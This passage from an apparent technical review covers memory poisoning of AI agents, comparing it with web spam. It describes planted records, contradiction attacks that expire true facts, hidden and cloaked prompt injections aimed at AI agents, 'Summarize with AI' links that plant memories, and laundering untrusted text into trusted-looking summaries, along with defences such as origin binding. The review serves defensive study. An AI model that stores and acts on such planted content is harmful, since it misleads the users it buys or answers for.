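Recency decay may not protect against planted records. Once a planted record and a true one have both gone unread for months, both have a recency near zero, so their ranking depends on relevance. This favors a planted record worded like the expected question. Decay helps if the office uses the true record more often than the false one, but it also lowers the score of true facts that the office rarely needs. An attacker can also make the false claim recent again by resending it.

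### What outdated records cost

Removing recency from the score would leave the agent with outdated facts. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 892 facts from the public database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Each memory system received the versions of a fact in order and then a question about the current one. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, ranking by similarity alone put an outdated version first 53% of the time.

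An obvious fix is to take the records most similar to the question and put the newest first. This nearly doubled the share of questions for which the current fact ranked first, but it made one of the two language models that answered from the top five records less accurate:

| Method | Current fact ranked first | Old and new versions both in top five | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
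| Similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Similarity, then newest first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Replace old versions when new ones arrive | 97.2% | 0% | 97.9% | 97.4% |

Putting the newest records first leaves the old versions in the list, and the models in these runs saw no dates. This order lowered Qwen2.5's score by 22.9 percentage points relative to ranking by similarity alone. When Murshed reversed the order of the same records so that the newest came last, the difference became a gain of 13.9 points. Qwen2.5 may have given more weight to records near the end of the list.

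Another comparison isolates the effect of the old versions. Two methods ranked the same record first for all 468 questions, but only one removed old versions from the lower ranks. Qwen2.5 answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with that method and 32.7% with the other.

Showing the year beside each record raised accuracy to about 95% for both models, even when the old versions remained. This is an easy fix if the dates are reliable, but writers who can choose the dates can directly influence the answer.

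Recency scoring also helps, but how much depends on the settings. On descriptions of software vulnerabilities, Grofsky's formula brought the newest relevant item into the top ten for 60% of queries, while similarity alone never did. On a large set of login records, the formula did so every time with a recency weight tuned to that data, but never with the default weight.

Yadav found a similar need for updates in software projects, where function names, settings and version numbers keep changing. When the model had to answer, it gave an outdated value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval, depending on the kind of change. With MemStrata, a memory that retires old values, it did so at most 3% of the time. Yadav is affiliated with the company behind MemStrata, and the tests used short, template-like statements, which are easier to update than ordinary conversation.

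### One sentence that expires another

Replacing a record suppresses it more completely than letting its recency score decay. An old record with a low recency score can still reach the top-*k* if it closely matches the question or the agent reads more records. But if the search covers only current facts, no question can retrieve a record that the memory has marked as expired.

MemStrata retires a fact when a newer one has the same subject and relation but a different value, so (office, buys toner from, Birch) replaces (office, buys toner from, Alder). It compares the subject, relation and value directly because similarity can't distinguish an update from a repetition. In a test on 98 pairs of statements, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original, and restatements 0.80. As Yadav describes it, the rule doesn't check who supplied the newer fact.

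Graphiti also marks a fact as expired when a later statement contradicts it. In nine long conversations, Fei and colleagues had one speaker add a single sentence contradicting a fact that the other speaker had stated. The sentence expired the original fact in 158 of 187 cases, while an unrelated sentence expired none.

A language model then answered questions using only facts that were still valid. It had answered 66 of the 187 questions correctly before the attack, and it got 64% of those wrong afterwards, compared with 5% after an unrelated sentence. This happened even though a filter removed every fact that the attacking speaker had supported, because removing the contradiction couldn't restore the original fact, which had already been marked as expired.

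Graphiti's default search is less exposed because it ignores the expiry marks, but this makes it worse at handling honest updates. On 150 facts from StaleBench, Murshed found that Graphiti ranked the current fact first 34.7% of the time by default and 83.3% when the search put valid facts first. The same change raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%. However, using the expiry marks also gives other writers' contradictions more influence.

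An attacker may not need a false statement. Suppose the office used to buy toner from Birch, and Birch now resends an old order confirmation. If the memory system treats the last document to arrive as current, this true but outdated confirmation could cause it to expire the Alder record.

Accidental delays can cause the same error. Murshed simulated them by having the current version of some facts arrive before the outdated one. With 10% of facts affected, a memory that replaced the existing record with each new arrival ranked the current fact first 87.5% of the time, down from 97.2%. With half affected, the rate fell to 48.6%. Once the current version had been replaced, the memory held only the outdated one, so there was no contradiction to alert the model.

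Replacement can also go wrong when the memory system misidentifies what a statement is about. Murshed reimplemented ERASE, a method in which a language model edits stored facts as new ones arrive. When Qwen2.5 chose the edits, it sometimes deleted facts about people or organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned. For 13.3% of the facts tested, the system returned no records containing any version of the fact.

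Marking old records as expired instead of deleting them makes such mistakes reversible. In Murshed's tests, this approach was as accurate as overwriting when the memory matched facts reliably, but it stored about twice as many records.

### Write times, waiting periods and the right to expire

A memory can set each record's write time from its own clock and ignore dates in the text when it calculates recency. Birch could then no longer raise its score by printing a later date, but it could still send its claim just before the office usually orders toner. If a language model reads or ranks the records, the memory should also label the write time clearly, because a date in Birch's text may still influence the model.

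Write times are a poor guide to which fact is current, however. Murshed shuffled either the timestamps or the order of arrival and measured how often the current fact still ranked first:

| Method | Both correct | Timestamps shuffled | Arrival order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the newest timestamp first | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Replace on arrival | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Replace only if the timestamp is newer | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

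Replacing a document only when the new one has a later timestamp keeps documents that arrive late from overwriting newer ones. But if the memory sets the timestamp itself, the last document to arrive always has the latest timestamp, so the rule stops working. A memory therefore needs to store both its own write time and the date the writer claims. The claimed date can help it order late documents from honest writers, but it won't stop Birch from claiming a later date.

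Another possible remedy is a waiting period, during which records from a new source get no recency bonus and can't expire other records. None of these experiments tests one, but the decay formula suggests how long it would need to be. If the bonus decays from the time a record is written, it would be 0.30 after a ten-day wait and 0.03 after 30 days.

A waiting period would also delay honest news from new sources, such as a first message from a company that has just taken over Alder. It would do little against a supplier that the office already knows, or one willing to wait. Established websites had a similar advantage, which web spammers gained by buying expired domains.

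Fei and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, which follows from their own-records rule. When a party searches, an expiry counts only if that party or the fact's writer caused it. In a second run of the 187 contradictions, Graphiti expired 155 facts, and in 83% of those cases the right fact dropped out of the top ten when the search was limited to valid facts. The remedy kept 153 of the 155 facts valid and in the top ten. When they applied it to the earlier question-answering test, along with the filter on the other speaker's facts, the model lost only one correct answer.

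The rule also makes the memory ignore some genuine updates. If Alder stops selling toner, the notice will probably come from Alder, but the office manager wrote the record. Alder's notice couldn't expire that record for the office unless the office had chosen to treat Alder as a trusted writer. The experiment used only contradictions that the memory should have ignored, so it doesn't show how often the rule would block a real update.

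In a softer version, Alder's notice would mark the record as disputed, and the agent would see both the record and the notice, with their sources and write times. This would need testing with the model that reads them, since both models in StaleBench made many more mistakes when they saw old and new versions together without dates.

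## Concealment: cloaking, hidden text and instructions to remember

A page full of repeated keywords may rank well, but it puts off the visitors it attracts, and a search company's editors can easily recognize it. Web spammers therefore hide what they have done to raise a page's score. Someone who manipulates an agent's memory has less need to hide the manipulation, because people seldom see the pages the agent reads, the records it stores or the ranking used to choose among them.

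### Hidden text, redirection and cloaking

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe three ways of hiding spam. The simplest is hidden text, which is part of the page but invisible to visitors. Spammers printed words in the background colour, attached links to transparent images one pixel wide, or used scripts to hide parts of a page. Google warns that hackers also add hidden text and links to other people's pages, so a page's owner may not know they are there.

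Redirection sends the visitor's browser to a second page as soon as the first one loads. The search engine indexes the first page, which contains the spam, but the visitor sees only the second. Search engines could spot simple redirects in a page's code, so spammers moved them into scripts, which crawlers (the programs that collect pages for a search engine) did not run at the time.

Cloaking means sending crawlers and visitors different pages from the same URL. The spammer's server recognizes a crawler by its network address or its user agent, the name a program sends when it requests a page. Some differences are harmless. For example, many sites leave advertisements out of the crawler's copy, and search engines may welcome this because advertising links are not evidence of a page's worth.

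### Comparing copies of a page

A search company can look for cloaking by requesting a page once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, then comparing the two copies. But the copies may differ without cloaking because the page has changed between requests. For example, a college's home page might profile a different teacher on every visit.

In *Cloaking and Redirection*, Wu and Davison (2005) fetched each page four times, twice as a crawler and twice as a browser. Words that appear in both crawler copies and in neither browser copy suggest that the server treats the two differently. They tested 47,170 pages from Google's top 200 results for 257 popular queries, and about 9% had such differences. They examined 100 of these pages by hand and judged 33 manipulative and 35 acceptable, but could not decide about the other 32. A search engine that penalized every difference would therefore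 have penalized many acceptable pages.

Their follow-up, *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, tried to pick out the manipulative cases automatically. It used two steps, because fetching four copies of every page would cost too much:

1. A filter compares one copy in each guise. It keeps the page as a suspect only if the crawler's copy contains more than three words that the browser's copy lacks.
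2. For each suspect, the system fetches another copy in each guise. A classifier trained on hand-labelled pages then weighs 162 features of the four copies, such as their numbers of words and links.

On pages from the popular queries, 93% of the pages the classifier flagged were manipulative, and it found 85% of all the manipulative pages. Wu and Davison then ran the filter and the classifier on 4.4 million pages listed in the Open Directory, a large web directory. The filter kept 364,993 pages, and the classifier flagged 46,806 of them. They checked 400 of the flagged pages by hand to correct for errors, and estimated that about 51,800 pages, or more than 1% of the directory, used manipulative cloaking.

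The extra copies were worth fetching. With only two copies per page, 23% of the flagged pages were innocent, compared with 8.5% with four.

The estimate is probably too low, because all the requests came from a university. A server that recognized crawlers by network address would have sent the same page whether the request claimed to come from a browser or a crawler. Wu and Davison mention a method patented by Marc Najork that avoids this problem, in which a browser toolbar sends the search company a signature of the page each user sees.

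### What an agent's user doesn't see

A person using a search engine sees the list of results, and an absurd one stands out. The user of a purchasing agent may see only the toner that arrives. Manipulation can go unnoticed at several points:

| What the user doesn't see | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The text the agent receives | A web page contains a sentence about Birch that browsers don't display | Comparing the agent's text with the displayed page |
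| The stored record | "Birch is a trusted supplier" stays in the memory for months | Reading the stored records |
| The ranking | Repeated true facts push the sentence about Alder out of the top ten | Keeping a log of the ranking |

Reading the stored records doesn't help with the last of these, because every record may be genuine, as in selection steering. Asking the agent to explain its choice doesn't help much either, because the model never received the record that dropped out. An operator could log each ranking, including the records just below the cutoff, and would again have something like a page of search results to inspect. The log would show the sentence about Alder in eleventh place, but somebody would still have to read the log and know that the sentence should have ranked higher.

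### Hidden text written for language models

Some hidden text on the web is now aimed at AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and about 87% of them are invisible to people. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page. Spammers used headers in the same way two decades earlier, and Wu and Davison found many containing keywords that only the crawler received.

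About a tenth of the injections tried to improve somebody's reputation. One site put the same text on 540 pages, telling AI systems that the page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should not trust any other source. Attempts to disrupt AI systems, or to stop them from using a site's content, were more common.

A phrase search misses a hidden sentence that simply states a falsehood about toner suppliers. It also matches harmless text, and in the main crawl more than half the matches were not injections. Google had the same problem in its own scan, where many matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

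Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They asked 13 language models to summarize 100 pages, each in four forms, and counted how often the model followed the injection instead:

| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
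| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers think the code helps a model detect that a passage was hidden, while plain text makes the passage look like the rest of the page. The low rates for the two longest forms are partly misleading because many models ran out of room before they could answer. The snapshot is a better comparison, since it caused few errors and still cut the rate by more than two-thirds.

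A memory record usually contains only text, so once an agent has stored a hidden sentence, nothing in the record shows that visitors could not see it. The text therefore has to be compared with the displayed page before the agent stores it and before any software strips out the page's code. Some hidden text is legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so leaving hidden passages out of memory would be more sensible than rejecting the whole page.

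Such a check would catch most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, since only 236 were visible. But spammers hid keywords because visitors would see the page, whereas the office uses an agent partly so that nobody has to read suppliers' pages. Birch could print its claim about Alder in visible text, and probably nobody in the office would notice.

### Pages made only for agents

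Cloaking would be harder to find, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their crawl would miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) explains how a site can recognize these agents. The software that controls an agent's browser often leaves traces, many of their requests come from data centres, and some companies publish the names their agents use. Zychlinski built a site that showed people technical documentation and agents a page asking for a secret key. In the coding tool Cursor, the attack worked with all three language models tested.

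The security company SPLX reported a similar result in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), using test sites that gave AI tools different content than they gave ordinary browsers. Both demonstrations show that the technique works, but neither measures how often real sites use it.

Cloaking aimed at language models seems to be attracting commercial interest. In *Quick Tip*, an article from a marketing agency, King (2026) openly argues for it. King warns readers not to do this to Google, which forbids it, but says that ChatGPT has no such guidelines and that competitors can use ChatGPT to copy a site's content. Conductor, a marketing software company, opposes the practice but names two commercial products designed to serve people and bots different content.

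Serving agents a different version of a page is not always deceptive. Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (February 2026) announced a feature that converts web pages into Markdown, a simple text format, for AI systems that request it. Cloudflare notes that popular coding agents such as Claude Code already send such requests. But the website also receives the request and can tell from it that the visitor is probably an AI agent. Search Engine Land reports a demonstration by the consultant David McSweeney in which a site answered these requests with different content, which Cloudflare then converted and delivered. Removing the format request before it reaches the site would stop sites from using it to identify agents.

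Search Engine Journal distinguishes between a visitor choosing a format and a server choosing content based on who requests it. Google's definition of cloaking also requires an intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. The distinction helps in judging a site's motives, but an agent that receives only a page's Markdown version can't tell whether people see the same facts.

Wu and Davison's comparison only partly applies to agents. Their filter ignored pages with three or fewer extra words because they assumed spammers would add many keywords. If a page names Alder to people and Birch to agents, the two versions differ by one word, so the filter would ignore it. A stricter filter would catch it, but would also flag many pages whose prices or headlines had changed between visits.

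An agent also has less time than a search engine, which can compare copies long before anyone searches. The agent could use a page at once but store nothing from it until a background check has finished. The check would have to fetch its copies from an address that doesn't look like a data centre's, or use the page as it appears in the user's own browser, as in Najork's patent.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

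The businesses in Microsoft's February 2026 study hid their text in a link. A web page offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company. Visitors can see the full link by hovering over the button, but they have little reason to.

Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. The 31 companies came from 14 industries, and one of them was a security vendor. The most aggressive of the 50 prompts researchers found in email links was written to store an entire sales pitch. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including the software package CiteMET, that are marketed as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

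Microsoft points out that many of these businesses' sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there. The businesses may not have considered this risk.

Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete stored memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, though it doesn't say which protection was responsible. Separating instructions from outside content is difficult here because the prompt appears where the user would normally type. However, the assistant's website fills in the prompt from the link, so it could distinguish these prompts from typed ones and block them from storing anything in memory.

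The study doesn't show how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant stored the memory or whether any recommendation changed. The storage rate could be high or low, since in the sleeper-memory tests described earlier some models stored nearly all the planted memories and others very few.

The study also doesn't show how many companies use subtler wording. Every prompt in the study contained a command such as "remember", but Microsoft advises security teams to find links by searching for words like that. If its own researchers searched the same way, they would have missed prompts that avoided those words.

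### Whether users would notice a planted memory

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's memories and delete suspicious ones, including any that they don't remember creating. That would remove a lot of legitimate information. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people and found no explicit request for 96% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 95.4%, for 7,051 memory updates. Users never asked for most entries, so an unfamiliar entry is no sign of an attack.

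Some of the remaining 4% may not be deliberate either. Dash, Wu and colleagues identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save" in the user's message. A prompt from one of the buttons in Microsoft's study contains such a word and arrives as the user's message, so this method would count it as the user's own request.

These figures describe how memories are created, not how often people review them. Microsoft believes users wouldn't know how to check, but gives no data. The lists in the ChatGPT study were short enough to read, with about 32 entries for each of the 65 participants who had any. A purchasing agent's memory may hold thousands of records, and few offices would check them all regularly.

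Users would be more likely to notice a planted memory if the assistant showed it to them when storing it. A notice could give the exact text of the memory and the page or link that prompted it. The user would then see "Birch is a trusted supplier" moments after clicking Birch's button, when the connection is still obvious.

Asking users for permission before storing a memory would be safer than notifying them, but more disruptive. In the ChatGPT study, about one message in 11 produced a memory entry, counting only conversations that produced at least one. People asked that often would probably start approving requests without reading them. An assistant could ask only about records that favour a company or come from outside text, if it kept track of where the text came from after summarizing it.

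Whether a user lets an agent store a note also depends on what the user knows. The office manager would refuse a note saying that the office buys its toner from Birch, but might accept one saying that Alder has stopped selling toner, because that could be true without the manager knowing it. The manager would have more reason to doubt the second note if the request for permission showed that the claim came from Birch's website.

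## Trust: vetted seeds, source labels and laundered origins

A claim about Alder deserves less weight if it came from Birch's website. The office manager can make that adjustment quickly, but an agent that retrieves the claim months later needs a rule for making it. That rule depends on the memory's definition of trust.

Trust in a source is confidence in the party behind a record. Alder, for example, is a better source than Birch on whether Alder still sells toner. Trust in a channel is confidence in the route the record took. A message the manager types after logging in is harder to fake than text on a web page. Trust in a claim is confidence that one statement is true. One kind of trust doesn't guarantee another, since Alder may quote a wrong price in a genuine email, and a web page of unknown origin may be right.

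A memory's software can usually observe which channel an entry came through. It can identify the source only if the channel authenticates the writer, and it cannot directly check most claims. Defences therefore tend to substitute trust in the source or channel for trust in the claim.

### Spreading trust from vetted sites

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) based a web ranking on trust in sources. Experts at search companies could recognize spam but were far too slow to check the whole web. With TrustRank, they check only a small set of sites, called seeds, and the algorithm spreads trust from the good ones along their links. It assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones, because people who make useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam.

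Trust should fade with distance, since every further link is another chance to reach one of the exceptions. A page with hundreds of links has probably chosen each of them with less care than a page with five. TrustRank therefore reduces trust at every step and divides it among a page's links:

t(i) = c · Σ t(j) / out(j) + (1 − c) · d(i)

This is Personalized PageRank, with *c* = 0.85 again and the good seeds as starting points. d(i) is 1 divided by the number of good seeds if page i is a good seed, and 0 otherwise. If a page with a trust of 1 links to five pages, each receives 0.85 / 5 = 0.17. If one of those five pages links to two more, each of the two receives about 0.07.

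Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on AltaVista's 2003 index of 31 million sites. They wanted seeds whose links led to many other sites, so they calculated PageRank with every link reversed and took the top 25,000. Many of these were spammers' copies of a large web directory. They removed every site that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They then checked the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178, each run by an identifiable organization such as a university, a government body or a company.

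To evaluate the result, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The first group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group and could classify 748 of the 1,000, of which 135 were spam. They then made groups of the same sizes using TrustRank:

| Measure | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in the second group | Almost 20% | Almost none |
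| Spam in the worst of the top ten groups | 50% | Lower, rising gradually down the ranking |

Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell an average of seven groups under TrustRank, while most good sites stayed about where they were. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam.

TrustRank helped less with the rest of the web. Of the sampled sites in the first ten TrustRank groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. These ten groups contained only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they received no trust whether they were good or bad. Gyöngyi, who helped design TrustRank, also judged the sites after watching how search companies' experts did it.

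### Vetted starting points in a shared memory

Fei and colleagues tested a version of TrustRank in HippoRAG2 that used each speaker's own records in a LoCoMo conversation as that speaker's vetted seeds. In their main text, the walk restarts only at those records, but in an appendix only half of the restarts go to them. Without an attack, the share of relevant records in the top five fell from 0.395 to 0.212, about as low as when the memory rejected everything the other speaker said.

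The defence also failed against attacks. Across six patterns of added edges, the correct record stayed in the top five on 25% to 31% of questions with the defence and 48% to 59% without it.

One reason is that answering more than half of the questions required something the other speaker had said, but the new starting points favoured the speaker who was asking. Another is that changing where a walk starts leaves the attacker's edges in place, so the walk can still follow them. The own-records rule did better on the same graphs because it removes those edges from the walk.

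TrustRank assumes that reputable websites have little reason to link to spam. That assumption is also weaker in a memory, because an office's own notes naturally mention suppliers it doesn't trust. If the manager writes that Birch's latest quote was too high, this trusted record connects "toner" to Birch. A walk that treats connections as endorsements would then pass trust to Birch.

### How far a trust bonus reaches

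A memory can instead add trust to each record's score. Aegis does this using a source label, which is attached when the memory stores a record and identifies the channel the record came through. Web pages, tool results and messages from other agents count as untrusted and score 0 for trust. The user's own conversation counts as internal and scores 0.7, and system configuration can score up to 1. A writer can give its record a lower label than its own but not a higher one.

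The part of the score that matters here is

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

Suppose an untrusted record competes with an internal one and the other terms are equal. The untrusted record ranks higher if its extra similarity is worth more than the other record's trust bonus:

w_s · (extra similarity) > w_t · 0.7

extra similarity > w_t · 0.7 / w_s

With the shipped weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the trust bonus can offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the false records were 0.32 more similar to the question than the genuine evidence, so the bonus was too small. Accuracy was 0.317 with the bonus and 0.300 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

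Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which moved the limit to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 0.475, or 56% of its value before the attack. A false record ranked first for 2% of questions, down from 87% at the shipped weights.

The toner records from the earlier similarity example show the same reversal. The manager told the agent about Alder, so that record is internal, while Birch's sentence came from a web page:

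| Record | Similarity | Score at shipped weights | Score at raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, from the manager | 0.60 | 0.360 + 0.105 = 0.465 | 0.270 + 0.245 = 0.515 |
| Birch, from a web page | 0.96 | 0.576 + 0 = 0.576 | 0.432 + 0 = 0.432 |

### When the answer comes from outside

In that experiment every untrusted record was false and every internal record was genuine, so the label worked like an answer key. Karunanidhi therefore built two more corpora in which the label was less informative:

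| Untrusted records in the corpus | Accuracy without the trust bonus | Accuracy at the raised weight |
|---|---|---|
| The false records, plus many harmless ones that no answer depended on | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The genuine records that contained the answers, with no false records anywhere | 0.858 | 0.042 |

In the first corpus, about 94% of the untrusted records were harmless, and the defence still worked. Karunanidhi warns that 0.700 is an upper bound. The raised weight also removed a lot of irrelevant text that might have distracted the model, and in a real memory it would remove some useful records too.

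In the second corpus, no record containing an answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions, and 96.2% of the model's responses explicitly declined to guess. Declining is safer than a confident error, but it makes the memory almost useless. An attacker can also hide genuine information from the agent by getting it delivered through an untrusted channel.

Karunanidhi describes the second corpus as a constructed worst case and expects the loss to be proportional, so that a memory with 10% of its evidence labelled untrusted would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. The share of untrusted evidence could be high for a purchasing agent, because the manager may have named the supplier, but prices, delivery dates and notices of discontinued products come from suppliers' emails and websites.

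### Whether a better weight exists

Karunanidhi concludes that a trust bonus of this form has no usable setting under the conditions measured. The experiments alone support this only weakly, because they cover one memory system, one embedding model and two pairs of weights. The trust weight was 0.25 times the similarity weight in the first pair and 0.78 times in the second. Offsetting a similarity gain of 0.32 requires a ratio of about 0.46, and Karunanidhi tested no ratio near that.

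Karunanidhi also overstates part of the supporting argument by claiming that, at the raised weight, an untrusted record cannot rank once any internal record has a similarity above about 0.5. The model read 15 records, so an untrusted record drops off the list only when 15 others score higher. In the original corpus, false records still made up 8.8% of what the model read at the raised weight.

That figure points to a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on the embedding model. Two untrusted records receive the same trust bonus, so if the other terms are equal, the one more similar to the question ranks higher. An attacker words the planted record to resemble the question, while an honest outsider usually doesn't. Any trust weight large enough to push the planted record out of the top-*k* will therefore also push out a less similar untrusted record that contains the true answer to the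 same question. At the raised weight, some of the poisoned records were still retrieved, but none of the genuine untrusted evidence was.

*MAP-Graph* (2026) multiplies similarity by trust, but if two records have the same trust value, the more similar one still ranks higher. However, *MAP-Graph* calculates each record's trust from its recorded ancestors, so it could distinguish between two outsiders whose ancestors have different trust values.

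A trust weight can protect the office's own statements, but it can't distinguish Alder from Birch if both are labeled "untrusted". The memory would need to record trust in sources as well as channels to tell them apart. Alder's authenticated messages could then have a trust value of 0.5 while Birch's web pages stayed at 0. Someone would have to assign those values, much as experts had to choose TrustRank's seeds.

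### A quota for untrusted records

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the model's input untrusted records may occupy. For example, the selector could fill 13 of 15 places with the most similar trusted records and reserve two for the most similar untrusted ones. Birch could not get a third record in, however closely its records matched the question. Trusted records could not take the two reserved places, so useful information from outside would no longer be excluded altogether.

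Search engines have long used a related limit. Google's guide to its ranking systems describes a site diversity system, which generally shows no more than two pages from the same site among the top results. Under that limit, each of Birch's five websites would get its own allowance. Karunanidhi's limit would apply to all untrusted records together, so adding websites would gain Birch nothing. But Birch could use up both places and keep out a genuine notice from Alder.

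Karunanidhi had not built or tested the quota, and no one seems to have published a test since. In the poisoning experiment, all three false records for a question usually reached the model, so a quota of three would have changed almost nothing. A quota of one or two would have excluded some of them, but it would still have admitted the untrusted records closest to the question, which were false.

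Keeping the genuine evidence on the list might not be enough, since the model answered most questions wrongly even in the variant where it usually had both the true and the false records. A useful test would therefore measure whether one false record beside a true one does much less damage than three false records do.

The closest existing evidence on a quota comes from Fei and colleagues, who tested a cap on each writer's share of an entity's edge weight. The cap hardly helped when an attacker promoted a wrong record. It helped more when the attacker added edges to an entity that the correct record mentioned. In that case, the correct record stayed in the top five on 58.2% of questions, up from 48.4% without the cap, though the cap lowered recall by about two points. This is only weak evidence about a quota, because the cap limited connections instead of places on the list.

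### Trust that outlives its reason

Source labels, trust weights and quotas all fail if the label is wrong. Web spammers exploited a similar weakness by buying expired domains. The buyer inherits the old links and the score that comes with them, although the people who made the links were endorsing the previous site. TrustRank would pass trust along those links too. Gyöngyi and colleagues reduced this risk for the seeds by choosing sites backed by established organizations, but not for the millions of sites that received trust from the seeds. Google's spam policies now forbid expired domain abuse, and one of their examples is casino content on a site that used to belong to a primary school.

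In an agent's memory, the reverse can happen. The content stays much the same, but it loses the mark of where it came from. This is laundering, which means transforming untrusted content so that it appears to come from a trusted source. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to do it:

- **Summaries.** The agent reads Birch's page and writes in its own words that the office now buys toner from Birch. The memory stores this as the agent's note.
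- **Tool echoes.** A trusted tool returns content that an outsider wrote. If the office's document search finds a saved copy of Birch's page, the memory may label the text as the output of an internal tool.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** Several untrusted records make the same claim, and the memory raises its trust in the claim because they agree.

An attacker needs no skill to use the summary route, because agents already condense what they read. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six language models with up to 14 billion parameters turn outside content into compact memories. The models were told to write helpful memories but were not told to track sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, 96% to 100% of the memories presented the outside content as the user's history, an established procedure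 or something the user had confirmed.

A laundered memory doesn't always cause immediate harm. With one of the smaller models, 99.0% of the memories were laundered, but only 8.3% led to the unauthorized action in the next task. Testing only for harmful actions would have made that memory seem fairly safe.

Asking the summarizing model to mention its sources didn't solve the problem. In 30 made-up attack cases, the same model's memories led to the unauthorized action 96.7% of the time with such instructions and 86.7% without them. The difference is only three cases, but there is no sign of a benefit. Filtering the finished summaries for signs of an outside source didn't help either, because the summaries no longer contained any. These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may summarize more carefully. Even so, having software keep the source label outside the text is safer,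 because a summary can't change it there.

### Binding authority to origin

Louck's defence does this. When the memory stores a record, software outside the language model labels the record's origin according to the channel it arrived through, and no later rewriting can raise that label. A summary inherits the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, and a tool's output inherits the lowest trust level of the inputs the agent gave the tool. Extra copies of an untrusted claim do not make it more trusted.

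The label then limits what the agent may do. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, a gate checks where the critical detail came from. Suppose the agent is about to order toner from Birch because of a note it made while reading Birch's page. The gate allows the order only under one of two conditions:

1. At least two independent trusted parties support the choice of Birch. The office's supplier register and its bank might count, but two copies of the same web page would not.
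2. The user approves this particular order. The approval works once, and it becomes void if the supplier or the amount changes.

Louck compared this gate with three other kinds of defence, using eight language models from six companies:

| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundered attack succeeded | Legitimate actions with trusted support allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
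| Judge records by their content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Trace how each record was derived | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Control data flow within a session, assuming the memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin binding | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Judging content stopped the direct attack but worked no better than no defence once the attacker had laundered the text. Tracing a record's history worked against manufactured corroboration but not against summaries or tool echoes. Origin binding stopped all 192 attempts through each laundering route.

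Louck represented the three rival approaches with simple decision rules, so the table is better evidence about kinds of defence than about particular products. The zeros also follow largely from the gate's design, since it blocks any action of the kind the attack needs. A more demanding test used Mem0, which rewrites the text it stores but could not change the labels. The attack succeeded in 50.0% of runs without the gate and in none with it, and the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through either way.

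The corroboration rule keeps the gate usable. When Louck removed it in a wider set of tests, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks the agents completed dropped from 96% to 77%. Even with the rule, users must approve any untrusted detail that lacks support from two trusted sources. An office buying from a new supplier would probably have to approve most early orders, and Louck has not measured how often two independent sources exist in practice.

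### What the gate takes for granted

The guarantee depends on every channel label being correct. Xu and colleagues tested missing and false labels on a similar gate, which matches the risk of an action to the authority of the memories behind it. With a fifth of the source labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. Forged labels were more dangerous, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the user confirmations were false.

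A label can also be accurate but misleading. If Alder let its domain lapse and Birch bought it, Birch's emails would pass an authentication check, since the check only shows who controls the domain now. The memory has an advantage over a search engine here because its records are dated when stored. Once the office learns of the takeover, it can distrust messages that arrived from that address after the takeover without discarding the earlier ones.

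Requiring two supporters limits the damage from one compromised source if the supporters are independent. In Louck's tests, an attacker who controlled two independent trusted parties succeeded 67% of the time. When the two parties belonged to the same organization, the gate counted them as one and blocked the attack. The gate can do this only if someone has recorded the connection. Counting sources had the same problem with Birch's five websites.

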